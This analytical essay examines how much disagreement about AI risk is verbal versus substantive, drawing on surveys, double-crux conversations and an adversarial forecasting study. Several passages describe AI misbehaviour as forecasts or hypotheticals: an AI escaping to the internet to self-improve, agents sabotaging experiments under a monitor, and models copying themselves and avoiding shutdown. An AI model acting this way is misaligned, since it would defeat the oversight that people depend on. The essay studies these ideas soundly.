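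The method does catch some disputes over definitions. In another of the paper's examples, the investor Marc Andreessen calls arguments for existential risk unfounded speculation, because he defines untestable claims as closer to religion than to science. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet, and improves itself on a poorly monitored computing cluster until it can kill everyone. The models recorded a disagreement over what counts as science, but classed it as stemming from a factual one about whether the arguments make testable claims. That seems right, because Andreessen and Yudkowsky would still disagree about whether an AI could escape in this way if neither used the word "science".

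### Where verbal disputes would be in the data

The models count a divergence only when two claims concern the same proposition, so people who talk past each other may not count as diverging. Suppose that Leila and Martin, who disagreed about whether a publisher could "upload" a dead novelist's mind, had both been guests on the podcast. If the models detected that the two meant different things, they would leave the pair out; otherwise, they would record a contradiction and probably label it a forecast. The share of definitional roots would rise only if both Leila and Martin had given, or clearly implied, a definition of "upload".

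Verbal disputes that the models recognised should therefore be among the pairs they excluded, which number 1,656 for existential risk, 1,489 for jobs and 765 for relationships. In many of these pairs, the speakers were probably discussing different things rather than misunderstanding each other, but the paper doesn't report how many. The excluded pairs on existential risk are 18% of the total, so at most 18% of the pairs could be wholly verbal disputes if the models classified every pair correctly.

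They probably didn't. Koçak and colleagues designed the first check to miss as few disagreements as possible, so it lets some false ones through. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the chatbot company Replika, says that conversational AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman is concerned about AI personas on dating apps because he prefers real human interaction. Someone could easily believe both, but the models recorded a contradiction with three divergences. Some of the 82% may be false contradictions too.

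People also often leave their definitions unstated. The models classified 39.7% of definitional premises as implicit, meaning that the guest never said them and the models inferred them by assuming that the argument was coherent. Inferring definitions is better than ignoring them, but it could hide the differences that a study of verbal disputes needs to find. If two guests talk about "losing control" without defining it, a model may supply the usual meaning for both, even if one means a coup by machines and the other means that people have come to rely on software they don't understand.

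People checked only part of this work. Two doctoral students extracted arguments from thirty of the summaries, then reviewed the 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from the same summaries. Both accepted 196 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. They had been less satisfied with an earlier version, which had missed some arguments. The paper reports no similar check of whether two conclusions really conflict or what type of disagreement each divergence is. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found about 74% of the divergences. When they found the same one, their labels for its type matched about 85% of the time. With labels this uncertain, the true share of definitional roots could easily be 8% rather than 4%.

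The podcast may also contain less misunderstanding than other public arguments. Koçak and colleagues chose it partly because Fridman tries to clear up ambiguous terms, which nobody does in an exchange of posts on X. The guests were mostly not answering one another, so the study predicts where two people would disagree if they met. In a real conversation, they might discover that they meant different things, or find new things to disagree about.

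The study still shows that when guests clearly contradict each other about existential risk, they mostly disagree about what AI will do and why, and seldom about a definition. Koçak and colleagues note that an adversarial collaboration between skeptics and advocates came to a similar view. But the 4% doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is verbal, because the count would miss many verbal disputes.

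### Would it help to explain the terms?

If skeptics and advocates misunderstand each other, teaching everyone the same vocabulary might bring them closer. Field's survey seems at first to support this. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The survey defined AGI for all of them as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Respondents then rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

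Field saw two camps in the answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others generally overstate catastrophic risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These are correlations, so many respondents may not fit neatly into either camp.

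The statements also leave room for misunderstanding. Someone could agree that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" because, like John Searle, they think no computer program has real goals. Someone else could agree because they expect companies to build AI that only gives advice, as Holden Karnofsky did. The survey would record the same answer for both, though only the second is predicting what companies will build.

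"Overstated" is ambiguous too. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views can be consistent, since a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may think both that Yampolskiy overstates it and that 5% is enough to worry about.

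Field's best-known finding concerns instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Of the experts surveyed, 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so presumably knew a little. The abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the concept. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

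The evidence for that is weak. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers about whether the risks are overstated. Even that 5% might not be an effect of learning the term, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Professional safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship, made up only about 9% of respondents, but they disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5 compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They presumably learned the vocabulary on the job, so this group alone could produce much of the correlation.

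The survey also included an experiment that tests the idea more directly. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. One was by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, two warned about the future of technology in more dramatic terms, and the last was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants were slightly more concerned afterwards, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. This isn't conclusive either, because only 87 people got that far, and a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor substitute for a course. But the result doesn't support the idea that explaining the concepts would change many minds.

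People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. In his 2019 exchange with Russell, LeCun understood the argument for instrumental convergence but still thought that designers would prevent the problem. Explaining a term can clear up a misunderstanding, but people who understand it may still disagree about what machines will do.

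### Nearly the same event, seventy years apart

The clearest measurement of how much wording matters comes from surveys, where respondents were not debating each other. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers, with two different wordings, when machines will be able to do everything that people can do. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. In both versions, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

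*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest survey wave with published figures for this comparison, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Each respondent to these questions gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On average, the chance that machines would be able to do every task reached 50% by 2047, but the chance that they would be able to do every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116.

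AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says its questions were nearly identical to those in the earlier waves. The gap appears in every wave. In the 2016 wave, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the 50% date for all occupations 122 years away, or about 2138.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
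| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said in July 2025 that results from a further survey in 2024 should be out soon. She was replying to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.)

The order of the dates makes little sense if respondents take the definitions literally. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as making incisions, reading scans and talking to patients, and so does every other job. Machines should therefore be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people at least as soon as they can do every task better and more cheaply. The survey assigned its versions to respondents at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI, and the gap came from the questions rather than from a disagreement between two schools of researchers.

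Grace and colleagues don't know exactly how respondents interpreted the questions about tasks and occupations. Respondents may think that an occupation is more than the sum of its tasks. They may also have thought of actual adoption despite the instructions, or thought of physical work only when the question mentioned jobs. But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job that they expected machines to take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder, which could explain the later date for occupations even if respondents understood both questions correctly.

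Answers can also shift when the event stays the same. The survey asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked others how likely this was to happen within periods such as ten, twenty and fifty years. Both groups saw the same definition, but the 50% date was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second's. People don't seem to have a precise forecast in mind before they are asked.

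The respondents weren't disputing anything, so this isn't a verbal dispute, but it shows how easily one could start. If an advocate says that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people in the 2040s, and a skeptic says that they don't expect it until the next century, both can be quoting the same survey correctly. Before concluding that two experts disagree about when AI will arrive, we should check that they answered the same question, asked in the same way.

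These forecasts are also becoming outdated. Since the 2023 survey, for example, AI systems have reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A new survey would probably give earlier dates for both tasks and occupations, but that would not necessarily close the gap between them. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier, yet they were still 69 years apart.

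Answers also varied widely among people who were asked the same question. The 2023 survey asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Of these, 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot", even though the survey had defined the milestone for them.

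## Does looking for a double crux settle these disputes?

Two people can try to find out what they disagree about by looking for a double crux, a crux that they share and on which they hold opposite views. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches this method. Duncan Sabien, who taught there, described it in a 2016 essay and suggested that it could help people think about existential risk.

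Sabien's example is school uniforms. Suppose one person wants them because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes, and another opposes them because she thinks they don't. If each would switch sides after learning they were wrong about this, they have found a double crux. They still disagree about uniforms, but they agree about what evidence would settle it, and he counts that as progress.

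He lists four preconditions. Both people must be able to consider that they might be wrong, and must assume that the other person has reasons for their beliefs and isn't simply stupid or wicked. They must also believe that nearly every well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it, and be curious about that answer.

Public arguments about AI seldom meet these conditions. A debater on a stage has good reason to hide which claim his position depends on, because his opponent will attack it. In *Double Crux*, a version of the essay for CFAR's handbook, Sabien describes people who hide their real crux in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping the other side will waste time on the rest. The method can also backfire when only one person uses it, since an angry opponent may see a request to discuss underlying reasons as a trap.

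The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence.
2. Operationalise it, by defining the terms, choosing a specific case and, where possible, asking what to do instead of what is better.
3. List each person's cruxes separately, then compare the lists and look for a shared one.
4. Imagine that someone has settled the shared crux, and notice any reluctance to change your mind.
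5. Repeat the process on the crux itself, until you reach something you can look up or test.

Verbal disputes should become apparent at the second step. Sabien says disagreements often dissolve there, and he counts this as a success. The handbook also repeats a story about people who agreed only in their wording. Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s, found that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

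### Night shifts for AI agents

Suppose Ines and Karim manage research at an AI company. Ines says the company's AI agents should not run experiments autonomously, and Karim says they should.

They begin by asking what "autonomously" means. Karim means that nobody has to approve each step. Ines means that nobody can see what the agents are doing or stop them. Karim doesn't want agents that nobody can see or stop either, and Ines is happy to do without the approvals, so this part of their dispute was verbal. They then ask the more specific question of whether the agents should run experiments overnight, with no staff on duty, if a second AI watches them and can stop them. Ines still says no and Karim still says yes.

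Each writes a list. Ines fears the monitor will miss too much sabotage and the staff will stop understanding their own experiments. Karim thinks the monitor will catch nearly everything and the company will fall behind if its computers sit idle at night. Only the monitor appears on both lists, so they each forecast how well it will work. If engineers secretly instruct the agents to sabotage 100 experiments next month, will the monitor stop at least 95? Karim thinks this is very likely, and Ines thinks it is very unlikely.

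Ines then imagines that the monitor has stopped 98, and notices that she would still object to letting the agents train the company's next model. An agent that decided on sabotage by itself might hide it better than one following an engineer's orders. They agree to discuss training runs later. For ordinary experiments, both now accept that the agents may work at night if the monitor stops 95 or more, and not otherwise. If it stops only 88, Karim will give up his night shifts, at least until the company has a better monitor.

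Ines and Karim's dispute is easy to settle because they share an employer and can run their test within a month. Two people who disagree about human extinction may find a shared crux and still have to wait years to learn the answer.

### Does it work?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of double crux. The handbook says the technique "has yet to receive formal study", and most of the evidence for it consists of reports from people who teach it or have attended a workshop.

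Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, made the sharpest criticism in *Contra double crux* (2017). He argues that cruxes are rare because most considered beliefs rest on several supports. For example, if he became convinced that the existence of evil is no argument against God, he would still expect to be fairly skeptical of God's existence for other reasons. Cruxes can also be one-sided. Lewis had a bet with a friend about whether MIRI was doing good research. He expected to change his mind if he lost, but saw no reason why his friend should do so after losing.

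In the discussion that followed, Lewis pointed out a simple check on whether a claim is a crux. If Karim would oppose night shifts whenever the monitor fails its test, he can't be more confident in night shifts than in the monitor. If he is 90% sure that night shifts are right but only 70% sure that the monitor will pass, he has either made a mistake with his numbers or has reasons for night shifts that would still hold if the monitor failed. Lewis offered odds of five to one that people trained in the method would break this rule in more than a quarter of cases.

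Sabien had allowed for some of this. In his essay, he says some people have about eight supporting claims, any five of which would be enough, and advises them to say so and carry on. He also told Lewis that he would lean towards dropping the method if people could find double cruxes in only 10–25% of disagreements.

Lewis suspected that the benefits of double crux come from its preconditions, because people who are humble, curious and willing to cooperate would probably have a good conversation whatever procedure they followed. He recommended what he had seen good philosophers do, which is to exchange their strongest considerations, starting with those most likely to change somebody's confidence. A CFAR instructor who had spent a year developing the technique broadly agreed. The instructor had seen it resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between CFAR staff, and thought most of its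 value came from using parts of it, such as asking what would change your mind, in ordinary conversation.

In his reply to Lewis, Sabien described the closest thing to an experiment on this question. At one workshop, two instructors taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien taught the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. He reported that the double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve real disagreements. But as he pointed out, only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into concrete observations or predictions. That step could account for the whole advantage, in which case defining terms and choosing test cases helps, and searching for a shared crux may add little. Testing this would require teaching that step to both groups and the search for cruxes to only one.

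Two further reservations matter for arguments about AI. People who weigh evidence differently may trace their dispute to that difference and then have no agreed way to continue. The method also directs attention to what the two people already believe, when they may not know enough about the subject. One reader of Sabien's handbook chapter had talked with several rationalists who practised double crux about a question similar to whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. None of them knew the subject, and they searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have consulted a textbook.

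### Three forecasters and a moderator

Oliver Habryka's *AI Timelines* (2023) records a good attempt to find cruxes about AI. Habryka invited Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (then at Epoch) to a three-hour written conversation about when AI would transform the world. They knew what a crux was, and Habryka kept asking for one, though they didn't follow CFAR's procedure step by step.

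He began by asking in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, which avoided the word "AGI". Kokotajlo's median answer was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. They were all answering the same question, so their disagreement was substantive from the start.

Cotra and Kokotajlo soon found that they agreed about the mechanism and disagreed about amounts. At the time, companies could still train much larger models by spending more on readily available chips. Once those ran short, they would need new factories and progress would slow down. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would arrive before that slowdown. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to do the remote jobs within three or four years. She remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% is "literally one bit of evidence", which is easy to come by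 but difficult to debate. Many disputes between well-informed people are about such differences in probability, and defining terms would not help settle them.

Erdil's disagreement, by contrast, was about how to weigh evidence. He gave a 50% chance that the sort of model Cotra and Kokotajlo relied on, in which computing power drives progress, captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he thought they could all be missing something, and he distrusted arguments with wild conclusions in general. One of the others thought this distrust was a poor guide to the truth, but admitted to not knowing how to make progress on it and suggested moving on, so the search for cruxes stopped there.

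They did better with transfer learning, the ability to apply old skills to something new. Suppose an AI trained on platform and adventure games became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of practice. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards shorter timelines, and Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's. Neither of them expected it soon, though, and it was not a double crux because Kokotajlo thought AI could speed up research without it.

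Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario, and each participant estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to a given stage.

| Events so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A model better than GPT-4 appears | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. It becomes a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model plays some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
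| 4. Agents roughly double AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does "basically" all the work of AI research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised Cotra, and without those numbers she would not have found that they were picturing different things. He had pictured an AI doing nearly all the work of running a company, while she had pictured one that did the research under human managers. He said that on her reading he would be far below 95% and might not move from 30% at all. Up to 65 percentage points therefore depended on the meaning of "all the work", even though the three people in the conversation were careful and had set out to avoid this kind of confusion.

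None of the three reported a new median at the end. But Kokotajlo and Erdil found something closer to a double crux over dinner afterwards, which Kokotajlo described in the comments on *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine-learning experiments but couldn't program. He expected that AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need within four years, and Erdil thought they probably couldn't within fifteen. If assistants could do this within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if they couldn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

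Two of them have since shortened their timelines in response to events. Cotra later wrote that hers had shortened substantially, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks lasting a few hours. Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30, and found the growth in AI companies' revenue particularly striking. Neither gave transfer learning as the reason, so the crux they had identified in 2023 wasn't what changed their minds. The conversation was still useful because it left a record of what each had expected.

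### A map of the disagreements

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) tried to map the cruxes of a whole field. Their diagram connects controversial hypotheses to the risks and research plans that depend on them. An arrow stands for evidence or a loose relation, not logical implication, so the diagram can represent beliefs held for several reasons, a kind of belief that double crux handles badly.

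Looking for a double crux clears up at least one ambiguity in the argument about takeoff. A sudden jump in ability could come before AGI, perhaps through a new algorithm, or after it, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. Cottier and Shah treat these as separate hypotheses and complain that published work had not clearly distinguished them. They also define AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, whether or not it acts like an agent. They say people in AI safety usually used the term only for systems that act like agents.

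Whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals appears to be a strong crux. People who expect such an agent have more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction and to demand near-proof that it is safe, while people who expect a collection of specialised services can hope to fix problems as they arise. But Cottier and Shah add that nobody had formalised "goal-directed" and that some researchers wanted to postpone the question until they understood what they were asking, so the search for a crux here led back to a disputed word.

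Cottier and Shah didn't make the diagram to persuade anyone, and their post doesn't mention anyone changing their mind because of it. They noticed that support for the hypothesis of a sudden jump had fallen in the previous few years, but couldn't tell whether people had changed their views or new people had joined the field.

The map also leaves out premises that were uncontroversial within AI safety, such as the claim that a machine can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. This makes it more useful for arguments among advocates than for arguments with skeptics. One reader noted that it omits a less technical crux, whether AI researchers will be careful and competent by default. LeCun and Russell argued about a very similar question that same year.

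### An evening at Harvard

Ordinary public events can change minds, at least among newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

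Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Of these, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one, and 54 chose the same range again. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

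| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The groups had begun with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with everyone else. Only two experts lowered their estimates, so that shift means little. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more receptive to some of the counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but nobody asked the two why they had lowered their estimates.

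Kestin and Soares matched each person's answers from before and after the event, so their comparison is sounder than the one at the Munk Debate, where different people may have voted each time. But they had no control group, both took part in the event, and one was the speaker whose case the audience was judging. The people who came to the talk, which was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were also unusually worried to begin with.

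Kestin and Soares point out that people also became more confident, and that those who changed their answers tended to gain confidence. They take this as a sign of greater clarity, but a persuasive speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not the arguments are good. The survey also doesn't show what anyone's crux was, or whether two people who chose the same range had the same catastrophe in mind.

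At Harvard, 29 people changed their views, while none of Habryka's three guests did. This isn't a fair comparison between a public talk and a search for cruxes, because his guests had each spent hundreds of hours on the question. Eight of the ten self-described experts at Harvard also kept their original estimates.

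## What happened when skeptics and advocates studied their disagreement together?

In April and May 2023, eleven skeptics and eleven advocates spent eight weeks looking for the cruxes of their disagreement, with moderators, a private forum and hourly pay. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design and carry out together to locate or test their disagreement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed this method. Philip Tetlock, best known for his research on forecasting, has promoted it since and worked on the AI project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

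The project followed a larger one, FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and to persuade one another. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists selected for their record of accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and hadn't had time to absorb them.

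FRI therefore recruited fewer people for its 2023 study and gave them more time. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The advocates, labeled "concerned" in the study, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics also had extra reading on AI risk and question sessions with experts, so if either side lacked time to absorb the other's case, it was probably the concerned side.

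### A fixed definition and a large gap

All 22 participants answered the same forecasting question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which annual world output stayed below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause only if more than 80% of a panel thought the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. The definition excluded the case where all humans chose to become digital entities, so participants did not have to argue about whether that counted.

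The median skeptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. The definition had replaced "doom" with a detailed description, yet the final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160, so most of this disagreement must be substantive. We can infer little from its size about other people, though, because FRI picked the participants for their disagreement.

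The discussions seem to have caused little of even the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, which had more to do with the recent release of GPT-4 than with the skeptics' arguments. Another reported a lower number after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to a "takeover" by AI, but had not necessarily become more optimistic.

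The label "skeptic" was misleading. One member of that group put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes when writing about the other side, because he considered himself concerned about risk too. Another called a 1% risk high. A third thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". The third step of the three-step test is whether people would act differently, and on that step this person was much closer to the concerned group than the forecasts suggest.

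### Could each side state the other's case?

In a survey after the project, participants gave the three best arguments for each side. Their summaries mostly matched what the other side had written about itself. Both groups listed the skeptics' arguments that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both also listed the concerned group's arguments that progress is fast, that alignment is technically difficult, and that competition makes developers careless. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement.

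That seems right, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics left out an argument when they summarized the concerned group's position. The missing argument, which was first on the concerned group's own list, was that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

The omission matters because this argument mirrors one that skeptics favour, that extinction is unlikely because it requires many things to go wrong. Suppose extinction needs five things to go wrong, and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Suppose instead that survival needs five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of survival is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of extinction. Both lists seem reasonable when we consider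 one step at a time.

A concerned participant using the alias Teshi called the first way of reasoning "default-success" and the second "default-failure". The dispute is substantive because both lists are about the same event and at least one of them must contain wrong numbers. But the difference in reasoning helps explain why eight weeks of argument changed so little. A skeptic can reply to each item on the concerned group's list and still assume that people survive unless a long series of events prevents it.

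Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to a difference in worldview. The skeptics started from the precedent of slow change and the concerned group from the extinction of less intelligent species, as Lohn mentions. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Another reader of the online summary objected that nobody can call this a worldview until we know whether the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. If it trusts long arguments only about AI, that might be special pleading. The objection is fair, and FRI says it would like to study other debates to check.

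### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it occurred. FRI used these answers to work out how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event didn't occur.

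FRI then ranked the crux questions by two measures. The first, value of information, is how much one person should expect to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. A question about a dramatic event scores low if the person is almost sure the event won't happen.

Someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Her probability of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. We can measure her uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

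| | Chance of this case | Probability of catastrophe | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 25% | 0.811 bits |
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 bits |
| The event doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 bits |

Her uncertainty after 2030 will average 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878, or about 0.769 bits. She therefore expects her uncertainty to fall by 0.042 bits, about 5% of the drop if an infallible oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen. The best question was roughly this informative for the median concerned participant. For the median skeptic, the best question was nearly 10% as informative as an oracle, but the skeptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

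The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer together two people should expect to be once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the ideal case, a perfect double crux, with Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether AI will transform growth by then, so by the end of 2030 they will almost agree about extinction.

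The best real crux was whether METR (an evaluation organisation then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". FRI paired each skeptic with each concerned participant, and this crux was the most useful for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best was the most useful for only seven. The median pair on this question were a skeptic, alias Blake, and a concerned participant, alias Yael.

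| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI combined the pair's estimates of the crux's probability into a single estimate of about 22%. On that basis, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The published figure is 21.48, apparently because Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found that it would shrink by 5.35%, and reduced the original 22.7 points by that percentage. By either calculation, more than nine-tenths of the gap remains.

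Yael herself doesn't expect the gap to shrink. If we use her own 31.5% instead of the combined figure, the average gap is still 22.7 points. The same is true of anyone with consistent forecasts, because a person who expected new evidence to lower her probability ought to lower it now. We get convergence from this measure only by assuming that the right probability for the crux lies between hers and Blake's.

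Unlike Alice and Bob, Blake and Yael mainly disagree about what it would mean if the evaluators found all three abilities, and this difference matters more. The discovery would hardly change Blake's probability of catastrophe. The median skeptic would react more strongly, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the discovery only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants would find the discovery reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

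Among the questions with answers due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most from hearing that superforecasters had become worried about AI, and concerned participants from hearing that well-known alignment researchers had become much less worried. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said such a change would make no difference to them. Participants in both groups presumably expected that whatever persuaded people whose judgement they trusted would persuade them too.

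### What would count as a yes?

The METR crux was supposed to be specific enough to settle, but a reader who tried to apply it was unsure what the third ability, avoiding shutdown, required. It could mean that an AI pays several cloud companies to host copies of itself, with new copies starting whenever somebody deletes one. It could also mean that the AI breaks into secure private computing clusters and runs there, which the reader thought would be much harder. Two people could therefore agree on everything a model had done in METR's tests and still disagree about whether the crux had come true.

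A skeptic with the alias James had made a related objection during the project. He thought that an AI might have the three abilities "only barely", and that having them did not mean it would use them to harm anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that this is a general problem. If someone asks whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while an unworried one may imagine a trivial incident that only technically meets the criteria. They will then seem to disagree about how alarming the event would be, although they are thinking of different events.

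This may have spoiled one potentially good crux. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but the median member of each said that four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not change their forecast. One participant said they would be easy to produce. Another called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because the estimates depended so much on what counted as a demonstration and who was judging.

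Answers also changed when FRI asked nearly the same question twice, about a pair of AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. Concerned participants' median probability of an existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Individual answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%. Because the answers varied so much, small differences in the ranking of cruxes mean very little.

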